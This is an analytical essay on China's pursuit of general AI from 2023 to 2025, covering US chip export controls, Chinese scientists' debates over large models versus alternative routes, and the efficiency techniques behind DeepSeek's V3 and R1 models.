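On April 28, 2023, Xi Jinping presided over one of the Politburo's regular meetings on the economy (Xinhua, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work*, 2023). The official summary included a sentence on 通用人工智能 (general AI, or AGI). *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide's analysis for the research organization GovAI, translates it as an instruction to attach importance to developing general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post* noted that the term was new to Politburo statements. They reported that the leaders asked China to "pay attention to" AGI, which is weaker than the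 Chinese verb 重视 ("attach importance to").

The surrounding text suggests that the leaders had industry in mind. In ChinaTalk's translation, published in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, the sentence follows passages on technological self-reliance, new sources of growth, electric cars and charging stations. Heide also cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defined the Politburo's term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Read loosely, that definition could fit ChatGPT about as well as a machine with the full range of human abilities.

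Zhu had made his proposal eight weeks earlier, but there is little evidence that it influenced the leaders' sentence. ChatGPT had been news in China for months, which is enough to explain the sentence, and the leaders expressed no preference among technical routes. Zhu, Zhou and Liu could all take it as support for their goals.

### Beijing's 21 measures

City officials had to be more specific, and on May 30 the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) issued 21 measures to promote what its official English version calls Artificial General Intelligence. The term again covers much ordinary AI. Six measures are about using "AGI technologies" in areas such as public services, medicine, finance, driving and city management.

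The first three measures concern computing power. The city would arrange for cloud companies to supply it to developers, would build new public computing centers, and would manage the capacity of several clouds through one platform. Liu and Kou had asked for something similar, but the idea was common enough that the officials could have found it elsewhere. According to a companion document cited by Heide, officials planned to pool and subsidize capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing center. Local developers of large models would get priority, and the city would draw on machines in neighboring Tianjin and Hebei if Beijing ran short.

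Five measures, items 7 to 11, deal with the technology itself, and the first four serve large models:

- Item 7 supports new algorithms and more efficient training.
- Item 8 covers the collection, cleaning and labeling of training data.
- Item 9 sets up platforms for testing models.
- Item 10 is about the software and hardware that large models run on, including systems for spreading training across AI chips.

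Item 11 calls for "new paths" to AGI and names general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The fuller translation by Hannas and colleagues shows that officials wanted a unified theoretical framework for general AI, with its own programming languages and testing standards, and robots that would perform one task after another in open environments. They also wanted research on how neurons connect and encode information. Much of this, including the search for a unified theory, resembles BIGAI's program. The brain research had a partly more conventional purpose, since officials hoped it would inspire new ways to design and train artificial neural networks, which developers of large models could also use.

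Hannas and colleagues cite item 11 as evidence that Chinese governments saw a need for alternatives to language models. Heide reads the same measures as part of a clear shift toward the approach of companies like OpenAI and DeepMind, with some research on alternatives alongside. Both readings have some basis, but Heide's better reflects the balance of the measures, since the city put compute first and gave four of the five technical items to large models. The number of items is a poor guide to spending. Still, city officials did not present the new paths as a substitute for large models or as a way to need fewer chips.

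One of the documents called the need for compute "urgent", which Heide took as a sign that American controls were obstructing Chinese industrial policy. The controls probably contributed to the 2023 shortage, but so did demand. Tao and colleagues attribute the shortage to the rush to train large models, and the A800 and H800 chips were still legally on sale when the city issued its measures.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), a longer plan issued the same day, shows a stronger concern with foreign dependence and makes self-reliance a guiding principle. An earlier draft listed core technologies controlled by others among the city's main problems, along with weak original research and a shortage of top scientists. The final version, as summarized by *Beijing Business Today*,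 called for developing Chinese AI chips for training and for smaller devices, and for building more computing centers. The State Council had responded to the same weakness in much the same way in 2017.

### Wu Zhaohui on brains and computers

Brain research was more prominent in a speech that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, gave on June 9 at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. Wu had been president of Zhejiang University, where researchers had built the Darwin Mouse brain-like computer. According to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a news report that CSIS translated, he described the joining of brains and computers as an important future direction for AI.

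Wu mostly described a partnership between people and machines, though the headline alone might suggest that a senior official was backing the brain-inspired route. The partnership would combine the perception, learning and reasoning of living brains with the storage and computing power of machines. Wu expected this combination to produce new and possibly disruptive kinds of intelligence, including "superintelligence". Such a system might need as much compute as any other, and Wu offered no estimate.

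Wu, a vice minister, was also enthusiastic about the existing approach. He said that ChatGPT had brought forward the era of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution, and that those with advantages in computing power, algorithms and data might be able to shape what came next. He is unlikely to have said this if he wanted China to stop competing on compute. His speech is good evidence that brain-related AI had support inside the ministry, as it had before the controls, but it does little to suggest that the ministry was looking for an alternative to competing on compute.

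### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 the American government closed the gap in its export controls that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping interconnect speed from the definition of a restricted chip, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a license. The A800 scored 4,992, just over the threshold, and the H800 scored far higher.

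Chinese companies could still have bought a larger number of weaker chips and combined them, so the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, two chips that each score 2,400 would match one chip at the 4,800 limit. If each has an area of 400 square millimeters, its density is 6 and it needed a license. If each has an area of 800 square millimeters, its density is 3, and the exporter had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

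Nvidia later designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, to fall below the new thresholds. For the A800 and H800, the company had reduced some interconnect speed but kept full processing power. For the H20, it had to remove most of the processing power, which is much harder for engineers to work around in training a model.

The bureau also tried to stop purchases through foreign subsidiaries by requiring a license to sell the restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Officials knew that Chinese companies were also using data centers abroad, but they only asked cloud providers and others for comments on the issue, so Chinese developers could keep renting the chips they were no longer allowed to buy.

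## Scientists' objections and the choice put to legislators in 2024

By 2024, many of China's leading AI scientists had said publicly that building bigger language models would not be enough to reach AGI. Several of them were building such models, and they objected mainly to what the models could not do. In April 2024, a computer scientist advised national legislators on how China might respond to American chip controls. He recommended open technology, shared infrastructure and industrial use, but did not propose a different design for AI.

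### What the scientists objected to

Hannas and colleagues collected the scientists' statements in their January 2025 study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Zhu Songchun, the harshest of the critics, compared China's achievements with large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, since the climb brings you slightly closer but can't get you there.

Zhu objected that nobody can interpret a large model's inner workings and that the model may leak data. Zhu also said that large models are poor at causal and mathematical reasoning and lack a cognitive architecture, meaning an overall design with separate parts for functions such as memory and planning. Opacity and leaks are reasons to distrust a model, but they don't show that it can't become general, since human brains are hard to interpret too. The weak reasoning and missing architecture are more serious,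 though Zhu was describing the models of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker at mathematics than those of 2026.

Yang Zhilin, who founded the language-model company Moonshot AI, used the same image for the opposite purpose. In an interview on ChinaTalk, he called the work on large models a "moon landing" and named computing power as one of its core ingredients. The best models had taken 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to train, and Yang expected that number to keep growing. He also thought the transformer didn't quite work beyond text and similar data. Yang and Zhu agreed that AGI was still far off but disagreed about whether larger models would help reach it.

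Other prominent critics were closer to Yang than to Zhu. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought scaling still had a long way to go but would not guarantee AGI. He wanted models "embodied in the world" and hoped studying the brain would suggest better designs, though he didn't think a general AI had to work like a brain. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named three paths to AGI: models trained with large amounts of data and computing power, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He expected scaling to keep working and thought AGI would come from combining the three.

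Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, complained that large models used computing power inefficiently and didn't truly understand the physical world. He wanted to combine them with physical principles and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them. *大模型及其发展趋势* (Large Models and Their Development Trends), a text on the institute's website, credits ChatGPT with opening the way to AGI, perhaps ten or twenty years off. It describes the human brain as far more efficient than models that activate all their parameters for every input, and calls for networks that activate only a few parts at a time.

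With ten times as many chips, Tang and Zhang would each probably train a bigger model and expect it to be better. Zhu would expect little from the extra size. By that test, Zhu wanted an alternative route, while Tang and Zhang wanted to improve large models and add to them.

Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming thought that a body and an environment to act in would help language models develop toward AGI. They also wanted to use learning rules taken from biology to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which they said required a lot of computation. In backpropagation, a computer works backward through the whole network to find how much each connection contributed to an error. Under many biological rules, a connection changes according to signals at its own two ends, such as the timing of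 pulses, so no error information has to travel back through the network.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, about two to make the prediction and four to work backward from the error. A rule that eliminated the backward work and learned equally well from each token would cut the arithmetic by at most two-thirds, equivalent to having three times the compute. That would be a large gain, but not enough to close a sevenfold gap.

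Some critics sounded as negative as Zhu. Shen Xiangyang, a former senior executive at Microsoft, endorsed the view that the existing technical route would never produce real intelligence, however ChatGPT developed. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University and an academician, said the major flaws of large models included excessive use of data and compute, weak logic, and a tendency to forget old skills when learning new ones. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation said researchers could achieve truly meaningful AI only by copying the structure of the brain and the mechanisms of evolution. Zeng said this in October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so he was expressing a long-standing conviction, not reacting to the new models.

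Several of these scientists complained about inefficiency, but none of the statements that Hannas and colleagues quote mentions the chip controls. The scientists could want more efficient AI for reasons unrelated to the controls.

### How common the doubts were

For further evidence, Hannas and colleagues searched a large database for papers from 2021 onward, mainly by Chinese authors, that contained both a term for AGI and a term for large language models. They found about 35, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of Chinese research on the problems that keep large models from becoming general.

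These papers can't show how many Chinese researchers doubted large models, because the expert was looking for work on the models' flaws and nobody counted the researchers who thought scaling would succeed.

Researchers can also work on a method's flaws without giving up on the method. One of the 24 papers surveys hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently, and another is about adapting large models to new tasks efficiently. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin both helped write a third. Researchers at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, which all build large models, also contributed to papers in the group.

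Zhu's circle accounts for much of the rest. He is a listed author of six of the 24 papers, and ten come at least partly from BIGAI, which he founded on the premise that large models are a dead end. The 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers is still the closest thing to a count of their opinions, but it predates ChatGPT.

In a summary of the study, Hannas and colleagues describe "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it ill-advised to rely on large models alone. The description is fair if it refers only to exclusive reliance. Tang and Huang also opposed that, but their statements give little sign that they wanted China to build fewer large models.

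Hannas and colleagues think this variety of research could give China an advantage, because American companies have concentrated on language models and might struggle to change course if these stalled. They compare the situation to solar panels, where state investment helped China reach at least 75 percent of world production. But solar panels already worked when China began mass-producing them cheaply, whereas nobody had a working design for AGI.

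Their other example is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go by combining two methods partly inspired by the brain. If anything, AlphaGo is evidence against their argument, because it came from Google DeepMind, which had plenty of computing power.

The Chinese state may also have a reason to favor Zhu's approach that is unrelated to compute. Developers can't fully control what a language model writes, which is a problem for a government that censors text. Zhu wants AI to be "value-driven", with explicit values that guide which tasks it sets itself and how it performs them. BIGAI's Tong Test, a set of trials for general AI, therefore covers a system's values, from self-interest to the interests of a group, as well as its vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. Hannas and colleagues think that control through explicit values probably appeals to officials. This is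 plausible, but they infer it mainly from China's early concern with the safety of generative AI, not from officials' statements about Zhu's work.

### The March 2024 sessions

General AI was less prominent at the March 2024 meetings of the National People's Congress and the CPPCC than it had been a year earlier. Yu's *Two Sessions on AI* found that only a handful of delegates brought up AGI research, and that most saw it as a distant goal with little connection to the economy. They preferred to discuss the use of AI in industry, in line with the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced at the sessions. Zhou Hongyi, who in 2023 had wanted China to copy the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, now said the country needed more time to catch up in general-purpose models and could meanwhile compete in specialized applications.

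Zhu told reporters on March 10 that China would find a technological path suited to its national conditions. This resembles the later argument for an alternative route, but Zhu does not specify the conditions or mention a shortage of computing power in Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). He said the key to winning the race was to train talented people. He also described Tongtong, BIGAI's prototype of a general humanoid robot, and claimed it had the complete neural and value system of a child of three or four.

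Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek was the main advocate of a national AGI plan, and he favored large models. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reported that his motion to the National People's Congress was meant to narrow the gap with the United States in general-purpose models. He asked for five years of special projects on computing power, data and algorithms, and for computing hardware under Chinese control. According to Yu, Liu estimated that iFlytek's model, which the company had trained entirely on Chinese hardware, could match OpenAI's GPT-4 within six months. He thought GPT-5 might then extend the US lead to more than a year, but that a well-organized effort could bring China level in one to two years. Liu had a commercial interest in this forecast, which contradicted the claim that China could not win a contest decided by computing power.

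Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, took the shortage more seriously. He complained that a "battle among hundreds of models" was scattering China's limited computing power, which he wanted concentrated in fewer models. He wanted the state to organize teams for a national large model, as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Zhu had used the same comparison in 2023, but to ask for AGI in general.

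Other delegates wanted more or better hardware. Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com urged companies to start using Chinese graphics processors, because makers improve their products fastest when many customers use them. CGTN's *NPC deputy* (2024) reported that Feng Dan, a computer science dean at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, wanted China to expand data storage along with computing power so that large models would run efficiently.

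Two weeks later, on March 24, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, told the China Development Forum that China should explore general AI by multiple paths. Hannas and colleagues cite this as evidence that alternatives to language models had reached the national level. They quote a newspaper report that lists embodied intelligence, groups of cooperating machines, and human-machine hybrids among the paths.

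According to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the speech, Wu also said that ChatGPT and the video generator Sora had opened the way to general AI and that large models had already become the mainstream technical route. He thought combining different routes was bringing general AI closer. His several paths were therefore additions to large models, much like those Tang and Huang wanted.

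In April, the government of Beijing's Haidian district, where more than 90 companies were developing large models, issued a three-year plan for one of these additions, embodied AI. The plan included humanoid robots that replicate some functions of the brain.

### Sun Ninghui's account of the problem

On April 26, 2024, Sun Ninghui lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on AI, as Tan had done in 2018. Sun is an academician and a computer architecture expert at the Institute of Computing Technology. The legislature published the lecture on its website four days later, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The blog post *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024) reprints the full text with a rough English translation.

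Sun said that every development in AI since 1956 had depended on a new generation of machines and more compute. He attributed the success of large models to their many parameters, large amounts of data and thousands of chips. Performance rose with the logarithm of each, he said, so developers could keep improving the models by making them larger. Sun noted a scientific dispute over why some abilities improve quickly past a certain size, but he did not call large models a dead end.

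He also reminded the legislators of an earlier route to AI that had failed. Around 1990, researchers were building "expert systems", which reasoned from rules and facts that people had written down. Japan developed special computers for this work, while China's own project used general-purpose machines. Expert systems broke down on complex problems because the number of possibilities exploded, and nobody could write down all of common sense. Their failure is a reason to be cautious about relying on built-in knowledge or special hardware, although machines can now learn from data much of what engineers once had to write by hand.

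Sun was also doubtful about the brain-inspired route, although Tan had recommended brain-like intelligence to the same body six years earlier as a technology for China to develop. Sun called AGI extremely challenging and contentious, and cited a 25-year bet that a neuroscientist lost to a philosopher over whether science would explain by 2023 how the brain produces consciousness. He said physicists had understood the large-scale world thoroughly before they turned to quantum physics, but AI researchers did not yet understand intelligence well even at the large scale. He therefore thought it would be difficult to find answers by going directly to the nervous system. The bet is weak evidence against brain-inspired AI, because it was about consciousness, which a general AI may not need.

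Embodied AI was one of the four research frontiers Sun described, but he expected large models to run the robots by turning data from cameras and other sensors into instructions for movement. As he described it, embodied AI would not reduce the need to build large models.

Sun then named four difficulties that China faced:

1. The United States led in top researchers, basic algorithms, large models, and the data and compute to train them. China was following, and Sun expected the gap to last for a long time.
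2. Washington had banned sales of chips such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 and had restricted the manufacturing available to Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. The processes that Chinese factories could use for mass production were two to three generations behind the world's best, and so was the performance of the main computing chips.
3. Chinese chips had poor software. Developers around the world used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors, and China had nothing comparable.
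4. AI was still expensive and difficult to adopt outside the internet industry, because each new use required a lot of customization.

The processing score used in the American export rules roughly tripled in one generation of Nvidia chips, from the A100 to the H100. If every generation improved as much, a chip two generations behind would have about a tenth of the processing power of the newest, and one three generations behind about a thirtieth.

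On software, Sun said that nearly 20,000 people were developing CUDA, 20 times the combined staff of all Chinese AI chip companies. That would mean the whole Chinese industry employed about a thousand people, which is hard to believe when it includes Huawei. He argued more convincingly that Chinese companies had products at every level, from chips to applications, but had not adapted them to work well together.

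### Three technical systems

Sun framed his proposals as three choices. The first concerned the technical system that links chips, programming tools and applications, for which he set out three options, labeled A, B and C. The blog's introduction presents these options as successive steps, but Sun's text presents them as alternatives.

| Option | Advantages in Sun's account | Costs in Sun's account |
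|---|---|---|
| A: Follow the US-led system and stay compatible with CUDA, as most Chinese internet companies did | Relatively realistic | Chip limits, fragmented software and scarce Chinese data make the gap hard to close, and it may sometimes widen |
| B: Build closed systems for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and the courts, as some large companies did | Complete and under Chinese control, with chips from mature domestic processes | Cannot unite most of China's developers and is hard to take abroad |
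| C: Build an open system with the rest of the world, using shared software, data and base models | Breaks monopolies and lets many companies make their own chips cheaply | None |

The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) reports that Sun considered option C the most promising. It was the only option for which he gave no drawback, though he didn't rank them outright. He also told the legislators that Chinese companies, which had mostly used other people's open technology in the internet era, should now become leading contributors to it.

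Sun recommended building C around RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set defines the commands that software can give a processor. Companies usually need a license to use one that belongs to Intel or another owner, but anyone can build a RISC-V chip without paying. Washington would find it much harder to cut China off from an open standard than from a licensed product.

Option C had a serious drawback that Sun did not name. An open instruction set makes a chip easier to design, but a factory still has to make it. By Sun's account, the factories available to Chinese companies were two to three generations behind, so developers might need ten or even thirty Chinese chips to match one of the newest foreign ones. A common software system would make it easier to use those chips together, but the extra chips would still cost money, consume electricity and have to exchange more data.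 Option C was therefore a better answer to CUDA than to the shortage of advanced chips.

Chinese researchers continued with the open approach. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced Xiangshan, an open-source RISC-V processor, and openRuyi, an operating system for such chips. Xinhua (2026) reported that the academy's vice president described its RISC-V work as a "Chinese solution" for the information technology industry. However, Xiangshan is a general-purpose processor, not a replacement for Nvidia's AI chips.

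### Infrastructure and factories

Sun's next choice was whether to compete on AI models or on infrastructure, and he favored infrastructure. He thought most of China's small companies needed AI services that were cheap and easy to adopt, but existing services were expensive to run. ChatGPT used 500,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, by his figures, and a single B200 chip cost more than $30,000. Sun wanted the country to provide data, computing power and algorithms as public infrastructure, so that companies could use AI as easily as water and electricity.

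General-purpose large models were part of that infrastructure. Companies would build their own specialized models on top of them, for robots, driverless cars or home devices, and a national network would supply the computing power. Kou Gang had proposed a similar network in 2023. Such networks are poorly suited to very large training runs, but this mattered less for Sun's purpose because small companies mostly run small computing jobs.

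The last choice Sun posed was whether AI should serve the "virtual" economy of software and online services or the "real" economy of physical production. He thought Americans preferred the virtual economy, and noted that manufacturing had fallen from 28 percent of US economic output in 1950 to 11 percent in 2021. China had the world's widest range of manufacturing industries, and its factories offered many uses for AI and a great deal of private data.

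Sun wanted the country to begin with a few industries, such as industrial equipment, where China was already strong, and medicine, where it could catch up quickly. He said AI would succeed if it lowered a product's cost enough to multiply the number of users and the size of the industry by ten. The technical difficulty was combining AI with the physics of industrial processes, which resembled what Zhang Yaqin wanted for large models.

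Sun accepted much of what supporters of an alternative route say about China's position. He expected the American lead to persist, knew the controls were making it harder for China to catch up, and saw manufacturing as a Chinese advantage. But he did not claim that large models would fail to reach AGI, so he responded to the chip shortage by stressing cheaper and wider use of AI, which depends less on having the world's largest computing cluster. His plan would have helped China benefit from AI even if American companies built the best models, but it offered no way to reach AGI first.

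The lecture was an expert talk that committed nobody to act, so The Diplomat gave it too much weight by calling it a strategic blueprint and a rare look at the leadership's thinking. The government had announced its AI+ initiative seven weeks before the lecture, so Sun may have been supplying reasons for a policy that leaders had already chosen.

Other experts looked for ways to make large models work with limited resources. In *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the gap between China and the United States in compute, data, algorithms and the surrounding industry. They proposed energy-efficient computing, "federated" data that owners could pool without giving it up, and models for specialized fields.

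In December 2024, Li Guojie, the chief scientist at Sun's institute, finished a review listing the questions that people in the field generally cared about. They included whether the scaling law had hit a ceiling and how to solve the shortage of computing power (Li, 2025, *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*).

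## DeepSeek and the dispute over what it showed, 2025

On January 11, 2025, Zhu Songchun made his fullest public argument that China should stay out of a contest over computing power. Nine days later DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. DeepSeek had trained the model R1 was built on with H800s, the chips Nvidia made for China in 2023, for a small fraction of the usual cost. Chinese scientists disagreed about what this meant for how much computing power the country needed.

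### Zhu's argument about confidence

Zhu spoke at a Peking University forum and gave an interview to Economic View, an outlet of the state-run China News Service. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports that he complained about a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which big data, compute and chips are barriers that other countries cannot overcome. Zhu thought this narrative was partly self-fulfilling. In his view, people and companies outside the United States lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly, while international capital flows to the United States, funds more research there and widens the gap.

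Zhu wanted China to follow the principle 你打你的、我打我的, which the English translation renders as "you do you, and I'll do me". The Chinese is more warlike, because 打 means "fight". Mao Zedong used the phrase to sum up the idea that a weaker army should refuse the battle a stronger enemy wants and fight in its own way. In September 1950, the month before Chinese troops entered the Korean War, he applied it to nuclear weapons, saying that if the enemy used atomic bombs, China would use hand grenades and look for the enemy's weak points.

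The comparison fits Zhu's advice to avoid a contest over compute. But a guerrilla army can wear down a stronger enemy because that enemy has to come and fight it, and American companies don't have to compete on China's terms. If larger models lead to AGI, a Chinese program based on small data won't delay those companies. China also didn't rely on hand grenades for long. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964, under the program that Zhu held up in 2023 as a model for AGI.

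Part of Zhu's case was technical. He called it a misconception that general AI is simply big data, big compute and large models, with compute as the only deciding factor. In his view, a general AI must be able to perform an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. He again proposed "small data, big tasks" as the way to build one. Investor confidence has no bearing on whether these claims are true, and Yuan's article contains no experimental results to support them.

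The part of the argument about confidence and capital doesn't depend on small data. Anyone who trained a good conventional model cheaply would also weaken the claim that the barriers are insurmountable. Zhu also counted China's large population as an advantage because it supplies "massive data resources" for training models, which is an odd point to stress in a case for small data.

He argued that compute doesn't decide the outcome. He didn't say that China would lose a contest over compute, and the article doesn't mention the American chip controls.

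Investment figures give Zhu's argument about capital some support. Li (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (Thoughts on the Path of AI Development Prompted by DeepSeek), cites American AI investment of $67.2 billion in 2023, 8.7 times the Chinese total. For generative AI the ratio was about 35 to 1. Private AI investment rose by 22 percent that year in the United States and fell by 44 percent in China. But Chinese venture funding for technology as a whole, once about equal to American funding, had also collapsed to 8 percent of the American level. AI chips can hardly be the main reason for that wider collapse.

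### How DeepSeek's models saved compute

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general language model, and then trained it further to produce R1.

V3 saves compute mainly through a design called a mixture of experts. A conventional language model uses every parameter to process every token. In most layers of V3, the parameters are instead divided into 256 blocks, called experts, plus one more that all tokens share. A small component called a router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token.

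DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If all 671 billion parameters had taken part each time, the total would have been about 6.0 × 10²⁵, some 18 times as much.

The true gain is less than 18-fold, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would be better than V3. A fairer comparison is with a conventional model that performs as well as V3 after training on the same text. If such a model needed 150 billion parameters, for example, the mixture of experts would have cut the arithmetic by a factor of four.

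DeepSeek's own records suggest that the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is about right. The company reported using 2.66 million H800 hours for this stage of training. If the estimate is right, each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The average is about a sixth of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is believable for a large run because chips often wait for data.

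V3's full training took 2.79 million chip hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour gave the famous figure of $5.576 million. Wu, Liao and Zhao (2025), in *DeepSeek技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* (DeepSeek's Technical Innovation and Trends in AGI), contrast it with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and trial runs, as the company acknowledged, and is a poor guide to the cost of running such a laboratory.

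Outsiders disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* repeats an analyst's guess of more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* reports that Chinese researchers and investors at a private meeting on January 26 thought the number was definitely lower, perhaps 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s.

DeepSeek's second saving is in memory. As a language model writes, it uses a mechanism called attention to refer back to earlier tokens. To avoid repeating calculations, the computer stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, so a long conversation can take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model to store a compressed version of these numbers. This takes up 5 to 13 percent of the usual space, so the same memory could serve roughly 8 to 20 conversations instead of one.

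Compressed attention makes a finished model much cheaper to run, though it does little to shorten training. It also suits China, whose chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory.

### Reinforcement learning and R1

R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned from mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, including its reasoning. A program rewarded correct final answers and use of a required format, but did not score the reasoning.

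The developers then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method saves some compute because it doesn't need the second network that the usual method uses to estimate how good each answer is.

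On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant's. This took 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the developers added several thousand example conversations and further rounds of training.

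Reinforcement learning saved DeepSeek more human labor than compute, since nobody had to write worked solutions for R1-Zero. It also made the model more expensive to use, because R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as it improved, and every token takes compute. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 200-token answer produces 25 times as much text for the same question.

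The result also weakened Zhu's complaints about the mathematical reasoning and architecture of large models. DeepSeek kept V3's architecture and got much better reasoning from more training. The evidence is strongest for tasks whose answers a program can check, but Zhu's household robot would face many tasks without such answers.

### Why rivals could copy it

DeepSeek was practicing efficient scaling. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company studied new model structures to get more ability from limited resources, and that it needed this research for "scaling up to larger models". He would presumably have trained a bigger V3 if he'd had ten times as many chips.

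The participants in the January meeting also thought that DeepSeek still largely followed scaling laws and might achieve more with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. They saw cutting costs and spending heavily on larger models as compatible, but thought outside constraints might lead China to favor cutting costs.

Because DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download its models, American companies could use the same techniques on more chips. The participants expected the makers of closed models to do this, and had heard that Meta was already reproducing DeepSeek's work. The interviewer asked Liang whether others would quickly copy the compressed attention. He replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection against disruptive technology, and that he saw his team and its accumulated know-how as the real advantage. He added that copying takes time and money, so a new method may still give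 its inventor a short lead.

Efficiency was worth pursuing even without a lasting lead, because Liang estimated that China was behind in efficiency too. In mid-2024 he thought that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model structures and training methods, and that poorer use of data doubled that requirement again, to four times as much. For a developer that also faced a sevenfold gap in hardware, the effective gap would be 28 to 1. Matching the best foreign methods would reduce it to 7 to 1, which would still leave China well behind.

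Chinese companies also benefit from copying. The participants estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the compute, because the first to develop a method must train many models that fail. R1 itself followed o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

Li gives a more extreme example, in which Stanford researchers trained an existing Alibaba model on the written reasoning of a Google model. The training used 16 H100s for 26 minutes and cost less than $50 in rented compute. Li says the resulting model outperformed an early version of o1, but might be less general than the big companies' models. The cost was so low only because Alibaba and Google had already done the expensive training.

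Followers can stay close behind at low cost, but this helps little if a country wants to reach AGI first. Zhu wanted original work and complained that Chinese companies had rushed out imitations during the "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023.

### Li Guojie's case for efficiency

In the review he finished in December 2024, shortly before the release of R1, Li treated the shortage of computing power as the near-term bottleneck for AI in China, though he expected the country's AI computing capacity to keep growing fast. He also pointed out that computing centers that mainly served companies typically used only 10 to 15 percent of their capacity. Raising that from 15 to 45 percent would triple the useful work without any new chips, provided that the idle machines suited the jobs developers wanted to run.

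Li was cautious about brain-inspired computing. He thought the brain might offer a shortcut, and that engineers should learn from its low power use. But progress had been slow, and for researchers in a hurry to reach AGI he compared the field to distant water that cannot quench a present thirst. A country that needs an answer to the chip controls within a few years has the same problem. Li also warned that copying biological detail too closely could distract from the goals of AI.

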